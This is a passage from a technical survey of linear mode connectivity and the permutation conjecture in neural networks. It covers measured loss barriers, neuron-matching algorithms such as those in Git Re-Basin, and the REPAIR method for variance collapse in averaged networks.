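Entezari and colleagues first measured barriers between networks trained from different seeds, with the neurons in their original order. They used the four data sets in the table below, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They evaluated only the midpoint network because they had found that the highest value on the line differed from the midpoint value by less than 0.0001.

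The first number in each cell is the barrier in training error, as a fraction, and the second is the test error of the trained networks. The fully connected network has one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, and the small convolutional network has two layers of 1,024 channels.

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.017 / 0.016 | 0.317 / 0.148 | 0.486 / 0.436 | 0.797 / 0.718 |
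| Small convolutional | 0.016 / 0.012 | 0.100 / 0.120 | 0.310 / 0.319 | 0.486 / 0.635 |
| VGG-16 | 0.896 / 0.007 | 0.879 / 0.061 | 0.898 / 0.168 | 0.989 / 0.472 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.885 / 0.008 | 0.844 / 0.060 | 0.897 / 0.169 | 0.990 / 0.426 |

In the two shallow networks, barriers rise with task difficulty and with test error. The deep networks don't follow this pattern. On MNIST, ResNet-18 makes half as many test errors as the fully connected network, but its barrier is about fifty times as high. The midpoint between two trained deep networks does little better than guessing.

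Depth alone can produce this effect. When Entezari and colleagues kept the width of the fully connected network at 1,024 and increased the number of hidden layers from one to eight, the barrier rose quickly. The same happened when they added layers to the small convolutional network. For VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers and ResNets with 18 to 50, the barrier was close to its maximum at every depth they tested.

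As the shallow networks got wider, the barrier first rose and then fell, becoming small for the widest networks. It peaked at about the width at which the network could just fit its training data. Entezari and colleagues compared this to double descent, in which a model's test error rises and then falls again as the model grows past that size. Part of the rise may occur because very narrow networks already make many training errors, which leaves less room for the midpoint to be worse. Randomly labeling up to 80 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images raised the barriers slightly but did not change the pattern. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu (2025) later analyzed networks with one hidden layer theoretically and found a similar rise and fall in the barrier that remains after reordering.

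Entezari and colleagues saw no visible effect of width in VGG-16 and ResNet-18, but they tested only up to 128 and 256 channels. In much wider deep networks, the barrier can be small even without any reordering. When Ito and colleagues widened VGG-11 by a factor of 16 and ResNet-20 by a factor of 32, the midpoint network lost only 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### An indirect test

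The obvious way to test the conjecture is to try every permutation, which is possible only for tiny networks. With one hidden layer, Entezari and colleagues could do this in reasonable time for up to 16 neurons, which have 16! ≈ 2 × 10¹³ orderings, while 32 neurons have about 2.6 × 10³⁵. They searched for the best permutation between every pair of 100 small networks trained on MNIST, but these networks are too narrow for the conjecture to cover.

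For larger networks, Entezari and colleagues compared a collection of networks trained independently from different seeds with a collection of random reorderings of a single trained network. The reordered copies satisfy strong connectivity by construction, since undoing each reordering makes them all identical. The researchers reasoned that if the barriers among independent networks behave like those among the copies, the independent networks may also be reorderings of what is essentially one solution.

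Entezari and colleagues made this comparison with more than 3,000 trained networks and found very similar barriers in the two collections. In shallow networks, the barriers in both collections rose and then fell with width, and rose steeply with depth, on all four data sets. In VGG and ResNet networks, both collections had barriers close to the maximum. Entezari and colleagues called this strong evidence for the conjecture, and added that even if the conjecture is not exactly right, random reorderings of one network are a useful simplified model of how barriers between real networks behave.

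### Searching by simulated annealing

They also compared the collections after searching for better permutations. Their search method was simulated annealing, which accepts some bad moves early on so that it does not get stuck. It repeats the following steps:

1. Swap some randomly chosen neurons to get a slightly different ordering of each network.
2. Compute the cost of the new orderings.
3. Keep them if the cost has fallen. If it has risen, keep them only with some probability, which shrinks as a setting called the temperature is lowered.

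Entezari and colleagues tried two objective functions: the average barrier over all pairs of networks, and the training error of a single network made by averaging all the reordered networks. The results were similar, so they used the second, which takes much less computation.

The search did not significantly reduce the barriers when it was run on five networks at once. This setup looks for strong connectivity, because each network gets a single permutation that has to work with the other four. The search did better with two networks, where weak connectivity is enough, and clearly lowered barriers on MNIST and SVHN for both shallow designs. On MNIST, it removed the barrier completely for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, and for some with two or four. It generally failed when networks had more layers, and it found no permutation that helped for VGG or ResNet.

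More computation kept helping. For networks with one layer of 16 neurons on MNIST, the barrier fell as follows:

| Steps | Barrier |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.470 |
| 100 | 0.331 |
| 1,000 | 0.190 |
| 10,000 | 0.105 |
| 50,000 | 0.055 |

The barrier was still falling when the search stopped. The longest search took 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, on a machine with one GPU. It tried at most 50,000 of the 2 × 10¹³ possible orderings of a layer's units, and the networks of real interest have vastly more.

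Simulated annealing was also a poor choice of method. In an appendix, Entezari and colleagues tried an existing technique for compressing two networks into one, which measures how differently each pair of neurons behaves and greedily matches the most similar pairs. It found better permutations than annealing did in fully connected networks with one hidden layer.

Every pair of reordered copies has a permutation that removes the barrier completely, but annealing could not find it for VGG and ResNet networks. Its failure on independent networks of the same design is therefore not evidence that they lack a good permutation.

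### What matching barriers can and cannot show

Ainsworth and colleagues objected that the indirect test cannot distinguish one basin from several. Suppose SGD finds ten families of solutions, and no reordering turns a member of one family into a member of another. Each run leaves its neurons in a random order. Two networks from different families will then have a barrier between them, but so will two from the same family, because their neurons are in different orders. If both kinds of barrier are about equally high, independent networks will look like reordered copies of one network, even though there are ten basins.

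This objection is strongest for deep networks. Their midpoints already perform at about the level of guessing, so the barrier can show almost no further difference between families. The shallow networks are somewhat better evidence, because their barriers are intermediate and still agree between families across many widths and data sets. Independent networks could have had noticeably higher barriers than the copies, which would have counted against the conjecture. But the agreement shows only that any difference between families adds little to the barrier before reordering.

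A direct test has to find a permutation for two independently trained networks and measure the loss on the line between them. The fully connected network above has a barrier of only 0.017 on MNIST before reordering, so reducing it to zero would prove little. A drop from 0.9 to zero would be far more convincing. The test also needs many pairs of seeds, since the conjecture concerns most SGD solutions. Testing strong connectivity requires at least three networks, each kept in one ordering. In 2022, Benzing and colleagues and Ainsworth and colleagues both directly tested pairs, using algorithms that match neurons far more efficiently than annealing.

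### Why a failed search cannot refute the conjecture

Any permutation that removes the barrier between two networks confirms the conjecture for that pair. Showing that no such permutation exists is harder. VGG-16 has about 10³⁵¹⁶⁰ permutations, and a failed search covers almost none of them. Ainsworth and colleagues concluded that the conjecture is "essentially impossible to disprove for any realistically wide model architecture." Benzing and colleagues, whose method left a barrier between narrower networks, likewise noted that ruling out a better permutation would take an infeasible exhaustive search.

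The width condition also makes the conjecture harder to refute. Networks small enough to search exhaustively are too narrow for the conjecture to cover, and a wider network where a barrier persists may still be narrower than h. So even a proof that no permutation removes the barrier at one width would not refute the formal conjecture, although it would be important to anyone who uses networks of that width.

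Sharma and colleagues therefore do not count a failed search as evidence for or against linear connectivity. This seems too strict for good search methods. If a method reliably unscrambles reordered copies of one network but repeatedly fails on independent networks, the failures make a single basin less likely. They do not rule it out, partly because copies are easier to unscramble, since every neuron has an exact match.

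*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) derives a consequence of the conjecture that can be tested without searching through permutations. It applies to convolutional networks trained on images that are equally likely to appear in mirror image. Flipping every filter in such a network from left to right gives a network that treats each image as the original treats its mirror image. SGD is equally likely to find either network, so under the conjecture some reordering of the flipped network's channels should bring it close to the original. Most trained networks should then be nearly symmetric, so that mirroring an image does little more than mirror the channels' responses and swap some channels with others. The argument is informal, since a low barrier does not strictly require the channels to match, but researchers can check the prediction on a single trained network.

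## Algorithms that match the neurons of two networks (2022)

Testing the permutation conjecture directly requires an algorithm that finds a good reordering of neurons for two separately trained networks. Researchers had been matching neurons across networks for several years, mostly for other purposes. In 2015, Stephen Ashmore and Michael Gashler were the first to do this with a matching algorithm. In 2016, Yixuan Li and colleagues studied whether independently trained networks learn the same features. Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi merged networks in 2020 using "soft" matching, which lets a neuron correspond to a mixture of several others. That year, N. Joseph Tatro and colleagues aligned neurons before training curved low-loss paths between networks.

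In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth and colleagues presented three matching algorithms and used them to look for straight low-loss paths between two networks, A and B. Each algorithm reorders the neurons of B and leaves A unchanged.

### Matching activations

The first method pairs neurons that respond alike to the same inputs. It runs n training examples through both networks and records the activations of a hidden layer's d neurons. Each example i gives a column of d numbers for each network, zᵢᴬ and zᵢᴮ. The best permutation P minimizes the total squared difference

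Σᵢ ‖zᵢᴬ − P zᵢᴮ‖².

Each term expands to ‖zᵢᴬ‖² + ‖zᵢᴮ‖² − 2 zᵢᴬ · P zᵢᴮ. Reordering a column does not change its length, so only the last part depends on P, and minimizing the difference is the same as maximizing the sum of the products zᵢᴬ · P zᵢᴮ. This sum adds up one score for each matched pair of neurons, and a pair's score is the product of their activations summed over all examples. Pairing every neuron of A with a different neuron of B to maximize the total score is a linear assignment problem.

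Suppose each network has three neurons and two numbers describe each neuron, such as its activations on two examples. The table gives the score (the inner product) of every pair of neurons, one from each network.

| | B1 = (0.1, 0.9) | B2 = (0.9, 1.1) | B3 = (1, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| A2 = (0, 1) | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| A3 = (1, 1) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The best of the six possible matchings pairs A1 with B3, A2 with B1 and A3 with B2, for a total of 1.0 + 0.9 + 2.0 = 3.9. A greedy method, which chooses the best partner for one neuron at a time, can miss this matching. A2 scores highest with B2, but pairing them first leaves only B1 and B3 for A1 and A3, so the total is at most 1.1 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.1. The squared distance between the matched neurons is 0.05 for the best matching and 1.65 for the greedy one.

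A layer of 512 neurons has too many possible matchings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm (1955) and its successors find the best one exactly. For a layer of d neurons, the number of steps grows roughly as d³, which is about 134 million for 512 neurons. Activation matching solves a separate assignment problem for each layer, so it finds the best permutation by its own criterion, and it needs at most one pass over the training data. Ainsworth and colleagues found that scoring pairs of neurons by the correlation of their activations worked equally well.

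### Matching weights

The second method needs no data. It looks for the permutations that bring the weights of B as close as possible to those of A, which again means maximizing an inner product. For a network with two hidden layers and no biases, the total to maximize is

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩,

where ⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The middle term contains both permutations, so the best matching for the first hidden layer depends on the matching for the second, and vice versa. A network with one hidden layer has no such term, and weight matching is then an ordinary assignment problem.

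With two or more hidden layers, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, an equality most computer scientists doubt. Ainsworth and colleagues proved this by reduction from the quadratic assignment problem, a classic NP-hard problem in which a planner must place d factories on d sites. The cost for each pair of factories is the flow of goods between them times the distance between their sites. In matrix form, the planner wants the permutation P that minimizes the total cost ⟨PCPᵀ, D⟩, where C holds the flows and D the distances.

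This looks like the middle term above, ⟨PXQᵀ, Y⟩, except that weight matching can choose P and Q separately. (Minimizing and maximizing are equally hard here, since changing the sign of Y turns one into the other.) The proof removes this freedom by setting X = C + λI and Y = D − λI, where I is the identity matrix. The expanded inner product then contains a term equal to −λ² times the number of positions where P and Q agree. If λ is large enough, this term outweighs all the others, so the minimum must have P = Q. The objective is then that of the factory problem plus a constant, so a fast algorithm for matching two layers jointly would also solve the factory problem.

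Matching a single layer while the others stay fixed is easy. The permutation Pₖ appears in only two terms of the sum, once in each, so every possible pair of neurons has a score that does not depend on the other pairs in the layer. The matrix of scores is

Wₖᴬ Pₖ₋₁ (Wₖᴮ)ᵀ + (Wₖ₊₁ᴬ)ᵀ Pₖ₊₁ Wₖ₊₁ᴮ.

The first part measures how similar the incoming weights of two neurons are, given the current order of the previous layer, and the second part does the same for their outgoing weights. The algorithm, a form of coordinate descent, uses this repeatedly:

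1. Start with the neurons of B in their original order.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. For each one, compute the matrix of scores and solve the assignment problem.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass changes nothing.

The search must stop, because every change raises the total and there are finitely many permutations. But it can stop at a local optimum, where changing two layers together would improve the match but changing any single layer would not.

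Several earlier methods made one pass from input to output and compared only incoming weights. Ainsworth and colleagues gave an example where this fails. Two networks, A and B, each have two hidden layers of two neurons and should output their positive input x. In both, the incoming weights of the first layer are 1 and 1.1. A's output depends only on the first neuron of each layer and B's only on the second, so the right matching swaps the neurons in both layers. Because the first-layer weights are identical, a single pass leaves the order alone, and the midpoint network outputs about 0.55x. Coordinate descent also compares the outgoing weights of the second layer, so it swaps that layer. This raises the score for swapping the first layer from 2.2 to 3.2, against 2.21 for leaving it alone, so coordinate descent swaps the first layer too. The midpoint network then outputs 1.05x.

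The difference is also large in real networks. For two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, weight matching produced a midpoint network with 51.0 percent accuracy. Stopping after a single pass over the layers gave about 7 percent, and Singh and Jaggi's single-pass method gave 1.4 percent.

### Learning the permutation

Neither method looks at the loss of the midpoint network, which is what matters for connectivity. The third method minimizes it directly. Permutations change in jumps, so the loss has no slope with respect to them that SGD could follow. Ainsworth and colleagues got around this with a straight-through estimator, a standard trick for training through a step that has no useful slope. They kept a set of free weights, which need not be a reordering of B, and repeated the following steps:

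1. Use weight matching to find the reordering of B that is closest to the free weights.
2. Average the reordered B with A, and compute the loss of this midpoint network on a batch of data.
3. Find the slope of the loss with respect to the reordered weights, and move the free weights a short step downhill as if step 1 had not changed them.

The free weights start out equal to A, so the first permutation is the one that ordinary weight matching finds. This method gave the lowest barriers of the three but took by far the most computation.

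Ainsworth and colleagues also tried, unsuccessfully, to match the networks by finding the reordering of B toward which the loss falls most steeply from A. They reasoned that if A and the right reordering of B share a basin, the loss might fall most steeply in that direction. They could find such directions efficiently, but along them the loss dipped and then rose to a high barrier.

### Barriers after matching

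Weight matching took 3 seconds for a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, 33 seconds for ResNet50, and 194 seconds for a ResNet-20 with 32 times the standard width, all on a single GPU. In a handful of trials, it also exactly recovered a random reordering of one network's neurons within three or four passes over the layers, a basic check that simulated annealing had failed.

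Ainsworth and colleagues then trained pairs of networks with different initial weights and batch orders. All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks on MNIST, though activation matching did slightly worse than the other two. After weight matching or the learned permutation, the test loss was lower midway between the two networks than at either one.

Git Re-Basin trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks of several widths on CIFAR-10, replacing batch normalization with layer normalization. Layer normalization rescales each example's activations using all the neurons in a layer, so it works the same whatever order the neurons are in. At the standard width, a barrier remained after weight matching. It shrank as the networks got wider, and for ResNet-20 it reached zero at 32 times the standard width. This was the first straight path without a barrier found between two independently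 trained ResNets.

The result answers the main objection to the indirect test of 2021, because it shows a permutation that works for two real networks. But people don't normally use networks this wide, since a layer with 32 times as many input and output channels has about a thousand times as many weights. The width probably explains part of the zero barrier, because networks this wide lose little accuracy at the midpoint even without reordering. The method did not remove the barrier at the standard width, where the networks need reordering most.

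On ImageNet, weight matching lowered the barrier between two ResNet50 networks by 67 percent. These networks used batch normalization, which stores statistics for each neuron, so Ainsworth and colleagues recomputed the statistics for each averaged network. The network halfway between the two reached 51 percent accuracy, far below the roughly 76 percent of a normally trained ResNet50. The researchers suggested that wider networks would close the gap but did not test this.

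### Merging networks trained on different data

Ainsworth and colleagues also tested whether matching can combine what two networks have learned from different data, which might be useful when privacy rules keep an organization's data sets apart. They divided CIFAR-100 into two parts. The first contained 20 percent of the images from the first fifty classes and 80 percent of those from the other fifty, and the second contained the rest. They trained a ResNet-20 on each part, aligned the two networks by weight matching, which needs no access to the data, and averaged their weights.

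On all hundred classes, the merged network had a lower test loss than either parent but was not more accurate. This is probably because its predicted probabilities were closer to its actual success rates than its parents' were to theirs. The loss heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, while accuracy counts only whether the top answer is right. The merged network did much better than averaging the parents' weights without matching, but worse than a network trained on all the data. It also did worse than an ensemble, which runs both parents and averages their outputs, and so needs twice the memory and computation.

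### Known failures

Ainsworth and colleagues listed the cases in which they knew their methods to fail:

- networks that are too narrow
- networks in the first stages of training
- VGG networks trained on MNIST
- fully connected networks trained on MNIST by SGD with too low a learning rate, or by Adam (a common variant of SGD) with too high a one
- ConvNeXt, an image network with few permutation symmetries, because many of its layers filter each channel separately and so tie the order of their outputs to that of their inputs

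VGG on MNIST is a surprising entry, since MNIST is the easiest of these data sets. The learning rate affects whether matching works without changing the architecture or its symmetries, so success must depend partly on which solutions training finds. To explain the failures with narrow networks, Ainsworth and colleagues suggested that their algorithms might miss a good permutation, or that some other symmetry might separate the solutions. They concluded that permutations are a necessary part of the explanation but not all of it.

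*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports another failure. It applied weight matching to networks that had started with identical weights and moved apart after a small perturbation, but the matching did not lower the barriers between them. In ResNets, the matching moved somewhat more neurons when the barrier was higher, but the correlation was weak. In the vision transformers and BERT language models tested, it left every neuron in place. Frankle and colleagues had left open whether such barriers arise because neurons trade roles. These results make that seem unlikely to be the main cause, although a better search might still find permutations that help.

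### Why weight matching works

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) found in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* that weight matching mostly doesn't succeed by moving B so close to A that every network between them must behave like both. They measured the distance between pairs of networks before and after matching. They also used the slope and curvature of the loss at the two endpoints to predict the barrier at the midpoint, which should be accurate if the endpoints are close together. A negative barrier means the midpoint network has a lower loss than the average loss of the two endpoints.

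| Network and data | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Predicted barrier | Actual barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 7.52 | 0.17 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | 0.93 | −0.18 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | 0.04 | −0.03 |

The networks stay far apart. If two weight vectors have equal length and start at right angles, reducing their distance by 7 percent raises their cosine similarity only from 0 to about 0.14. The predicted barriers are also much too high, except on MNIST, so the networks are not close enough for the prediction to work.

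Ito and colleagues explained the low barriers by breaking each weight matrix into simple parts with the singular value decomposition:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies that by the strength sᵢ (the singular value), and adds the result to the output along the direction uᵢ. Ten networks trained with different seeds had nearly the same strengths but different directions. Reordering neurons changes only the directions.

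In this form, weight matching maximizes a sum over all pairs of parts, one from each network. Each pair contributes the product of its two strengths, multiplied by how well the output directions agree and by how well the input directions agree. Pairs of strong parts dominate the sum, so the best permutation mainly aligns the strongest directions. A hidden layer's inputs also lie mostly along its strongest directions, so aligning these few directions can make two layers respond alike to real data, even if most of their weights still disagree.

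For example, suppose a layer in each network has one part of strength 5 and a hundred parts of strength 1. All the directions in one network start at right angles to those in the other, and matching aligns only the strong part. The squared distance between the two weight matrices falls from 2 × (25 + 100) = 250 to 200, so the distance falls by about 11 percent. But for any input along the strong direction, the two layers and their average now give exactly the same output.

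The measurements broadly fit this account. On a scale where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones, matching raised the alignment between two networks from almost 0 to at most about 0.2 for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and the strong directions became better aligned than the rest. The midpoint network was more closely aligned with the two originals, and in fully connected networks its strong directions had an alignment of more than 0.8 with theirs. The account may also explain why the learning rate matters. Ito and colleagues found that a higher learning rate and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which both make weight matching more successful, also leave fewer strong directions to align.

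Activation matching gave almost the same results, presumably for the same reason, but permutations learned by directly minimizing the midpoint loss did not. For VGG-11, these reduced the barrier to 0.06, although the distance between the networks did not shrink and the alignment of their strong directions was only 0.04. (Ito and colleagues used a later version of this method, which may end up further from the weight-matching solution than the original.) So a permutation can nearly remove a barrier without pairing neurons that have similar functions. Such permutations are less useful for merging three or more networks, because two networks that each connect to a third may still have a barrier between them.

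### Later matching methods

Weight matching visits the layers in random order, and Crisostomi found that this order alone changed the accuracy of the merged network by up to 10 percent. Crisostomi's alternative updates all the layers together and always gives the same result. It uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a general method for optimization under constraints. Each permutation is replaced with a table of fractions whose rows and columns each add up to 1, so a neuron of B can correspond partly to several neurons of A. Each step calculates how the total similarity changes with each table entry, solves one assignment problem per layer to find the most promising permutations, and moves the tables partway toward them. For pairs of networks, this method achieved the same accuracy as weight matching.

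Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, reported a clearer gain on neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that each store one three-dimensional scene and can draw it from any viewpoint. Their method also starts with partial correspondences, which it sharpens into a permutation in three stages while working from the input layer to the output layer. A final round of weight matching refines the result. They trained two NeRFs with different seeds for each of eight scenes and compared images from the midpoint networks with the correct images. For the learned permutation in this comparison, they used a version of the method that relies only on the weights. The scores are in decibels, and a gain of 3 decibels cuts the squared error in half.

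| Matching method | Needs data | Image quality at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 6.2 |
| Weight matching | no | 11.1 |
| Learned permutation (weights only) | no | 11.8 |
| Horioka and colleagues | no | 14.4 |
| Activation matching | yes | 16.2 |

The new method took 6 seconds. Weight matching took 154 seconds with ten random layer orders. With a fixed order, it took 15 seconds but gave slightly worse images. The gain depends on the number of sharpening stages, since two stages gave a score of 12.9 and five gave 13.5. A large barrier remains, because a well-trained NeRF typically scores about 30 on these scenes.

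Weight matching perfectly realigned copies of a single NeRF whose neurons had been reordered, but it did poorly on independently trained NeRFs. Horioka and colleagues found better permutations for these with their own method, and even better ones with activation matching.

Other methods merge only some of the neurons. *PLeaS* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2024) merges the most similar pairs in each layer and keeps the remaining neurons of both networks. If k of the d pairs merge, the new layer has 2d − k neurons. The method then refits the weights so that each layer reproduces the combined activations of the two originals as closely as possible. For networks trained on different data sets, this improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points over earlier merging methods at the same size. *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* (Morelli and Eckstein, 2026) also merges only some of the neurons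 but skips the refitting. With two networks trained on different parts of MNIST, a merged network with 1.45 times the weights of one parent had an accuracy closer to that of an ensemble than to that of a full merge. Some neurons evidently have a much better match in the other network than others do. Neither method tests linear connectivity when it leaves neurons unmerged, because the resulting network is larger than its parents and does not lie on the line between them.

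Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, look for permutations that keep the two networks from interfering with each other, instead of pairing similar neurons. The weights of A should give roughly zero when applied to the activations of B, and vice versa. The averaged network can then carry out both computations at once, and its output is close to a scaled-down sum of the two original outputs. Each layer has its own problem, but this time it is a quadratic assignment problem like the one about factories, so they solve it approximately with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. After rescaling the final outputs, they found low-loss straight paths between networks narrower than those needed for interpolation without reordering. By adding the weights instead of averaging them, they also merged a network trained on MNIST with one trained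 on Fashion-MNIST, and two networks trained on different halves of the CIFAR-10 classes. Weight matching works poorly in both cases, since networks trained for different tasks may have few similar neurons to pair.

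## What the midpoint network computes (2022–2026)

Even when two networks are matched well, the network halfway between them can perform poorly. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found that the midpoint of two aligned ResNet50s can classify fewer than 1 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly. They traced much of the problem to averaging, which weakens the signals inside a network. Rescaling those signals raised the accuracy to 56.5 percent.

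### Variance collapse

Jordan and colleagues ran training examples through midpoint networks and measured how much each neuron's activation varied from one example to the next. This variance fell almost to zero by the last layer of a 35-layer fully connected network, and it fell more than tenfold in VGG and ResNet50 networks. A network cannot distinguish images if the activations in its last layers are nearly the same for all of them.

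The reason is easiest to see in the first hidden layer. Let X₁ be a neuron's weighted sum in network A and X₂ the weighted sum of its partner in network B. Both neurons receive the same pixels, so averaging their weights averages their sums, and the midpoint neuron computes (X₁ + X₂)/2. If X₁ and X₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is r, the variance of the average is

¼(1 + 1 + 2r) = (1 + r)/2.

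Perfectly correlated neurons have r = 1 and lose no variance. Jordan and colleagues found that r is typically about 0.4 for matched neurons, which therefore keep about 70% of their variance. Unrelated neurons, with r = 0, would keep 50%.

The loss of variance compounds in later layers, because each layer again averages imperfectly matched neurons and its inputs are already weakened. If each layer removed 30 percent of the variance, 17 percent would remain after five layers and 3 percent after ten. These figures are rough, since the formula is exact only for the first layer. But the measured variance did shrink with depth, and it shrank faster when the networks were not aligned.

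In a ReLU network without biases, weaker signals alone would not change the predicted classes, because shrinking all the activations in a layer by the same factor shrinks all the final scores equally. Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, showed how biases make the shrinkage harmful. Suppose each layer halves whatever passes through it. After eight layers, the signal from the input is 256 times weaker, but a bias added in the seventh layer has been halved only once. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. In eight-layer linear networks (networks without activation functions), Qu and Horvath saw the part of the output that depends on the input fade toward zero while the constant part grew and overtook it.

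### How REPAIR works

REPAIR gives each neuron or channel of an averaged network the mean and spread that it would have if averaging had not weakened it. For a network a fraction α of the way from A to B, the targets are

mean = (1 − α)·mean(X₁) + α·mean(X₂),
std = (1 − α)·std(X₁) + α·std(X₂),

where std is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The method has four steps:

1. Run about 5,000 training examples through A and the aligned B, and record the mean and standard deviation of every channel.
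2. Add a batch normalization layer after each layer to be corrected in the averaged network, and set it to produce the target values.
3. Run training examples through the averaged network so that the added layers can measure its actual statistics.
4. Freeze these statistics and fold the added layers into the weights and biases before them.

REPAIR produces a network with the original architecture. For a first-layer neuron with r = 0.4, the standard deviation at the midpoint is √0.7 ≈ 0.84 times its original value, so REPAIR multiplies the neuron's variation by about 1.2. The method requires no labels or training.

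A version that requires less computation calculates the factors from the endpoint networks alone, using the formula for the first layer at every depth. On MNIST, midpoint networks corrected this way had over 90 percent accuracy with up to 27 layers, compared with 6 layers without correction. The method did not help much with ResNet50 on ImageNet.

Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which subtract a stored mean and divide by a stored standard deviation. After averaging, the stored values still describe the endpoints' stronger signals, so the layers divide the midpoint's weaker signals by too much. Recomputing the stored values on training data, called a BatchNorm reset, fixes this. If every convolutional layer has batch normalization after it, applying REPAIR to the convolutional outputs is mathematically the same as a reset. Unlike a reset, REPAIR also works in networks without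 batch normalization and can correct the outputs of residual blocks, the groups of layers that a skip connection bypasses. For ResNet50, correcting the convolutional outputs gave 53.2 percent accuracy, and correcting the block outputs as well gave 56.5 percent.

The table shows the test accuracy of midpoint networks between aligned endpoints, in percent.

| Network and data | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
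|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-20, 8 times standard width, CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| The same with layer normalization | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | below 1 | 41.1 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 |
| ResNet50, double width, ImageNet | below 1 | 64.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 midpoint comes within 1.5 points of its endpoints. On ImageNet, ResNet50 still has a barrier of 20.1 points, and doubling the network's width reduces it to 12.9. Barriers shrank with width in every test, with or without REPAIR. In VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, the barrier grew with depth before REPAIR but stayed small and roughly constant after it.

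The layer normalization row explains a contradiction between earlier results. Singh and Jaggi's soft matching had left a barrier of 16 points between standard ResNets, while Ainsworth and colleagues reported none between wide ones, even with simpler matching. Ainsworth and colleagues used layer normalization, which computes its statistics separately for every input and may therefore stop the loss of variance from compounding. It also made the networks slightly less accurate. A ResNet-20 reached 92.4 percent, compared with 93.6 percent for the standard version.

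Jordan and colleagues also repeated the experiment of merging two networks trained on unequal shares of the CIFAR-100 classes. Their best merged network had a test loss of 1.30, compared with 1.73 for Ainsworth and colleagues. But each parent predicts the classes it saw most often too frequently, and a much simpler correction, scaling down the scores of those classes in a single parent, improved the loss by more than merging did.

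REPAIR does not always help. Qu and Horvath merged plain VGG-16 networks, which have no normalization layers, after activation matching. The endpoints had about 92 percent accuracy. The midpoint had 46.5 percent without correction, 39.1 percent with REPAIR, and 84.7 percent when they rescaled the activations but did not shift their means. Qu and Horvath suggest that the shift restores a constant offset that can drown out a weak signal. These results are hard to reconcile with the small VGG barriers that Jordan and colleagues reported, though differences in training may be responsible. REPAIR remained the better choice for ResNets and on ImageNet.

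The same loss of variance occurs when the two networks have learned different tasks. In *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024) merged models that had been fine-tuned for separate tasks, starting from two independently pretrained networks. Permuting the neurons was not enough, and the merged model's activations drifted further from those of each specialist with every layer. Correcting the activations separately for each task improved accuracy significantly, but the user then has to know which task an input belongs to.

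### Does a repaired midpoint count?

Linear connectivity depends on the networks along the straight line between two trained networks, and REPAIR changes these interpolated networks. Jordan and colleagues acknowledged that their results therefore fall outside strict linear interpolation, but added that some such correction seems necessary at practical widths unless the networks use layer normalization.

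There is a good case for allowing a BatchNorm reset in tests of linear mode connectivity. Batch normalization uses the current batch's mean and variance during training, and stored values only in the finished network. With a reset, each averaged network is therefore evaluated nearly as it would have been during training, and the trained weights stay exactly on the line. Most of the improvement for ResNet50 comes from the reset.

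The case is weaker for networks without batch normalization, where REPAIR alters the weights themselves. It changes nothing at the two ends of the line, where the activations already have the right statistics, so the repaired networks form a curved path from A to B. This path is more informative than the curved paths found in 2018, which needed no reordering but were found by minimizing the loss along the path. REPAIR uses a fixed formula with two numbers per channel. The curved path still does not show that A and B share a basin in the strict sense.

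The correction can also account for some of the accuracy gain that researchers might credit to the permutation. In *Harmony in Diversity* (2024), averaging two VGG-11 networks of 8 times the standard width without alignment gave an accuracy no better than guessing, but REPAIR raised it above 70 percent. Researchers should therefore compare the barrier after alignment and REPAIR with the barrier after REPAIR alone, using the same networks. Jordan and colleagues made this comparison and found that REPAIR alone is effective near the endpoints, but a good midpoint also requires alignment.

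Ito and colleagues address a similar question for very wide networks. They count two networks as linearly connected if the loss on the line between them is low after multiplying all the final scores by one well-chosen number. This is a milder correction than REPAIR because it cannot change which class a network predicts.

### Averaging weights and averaging features

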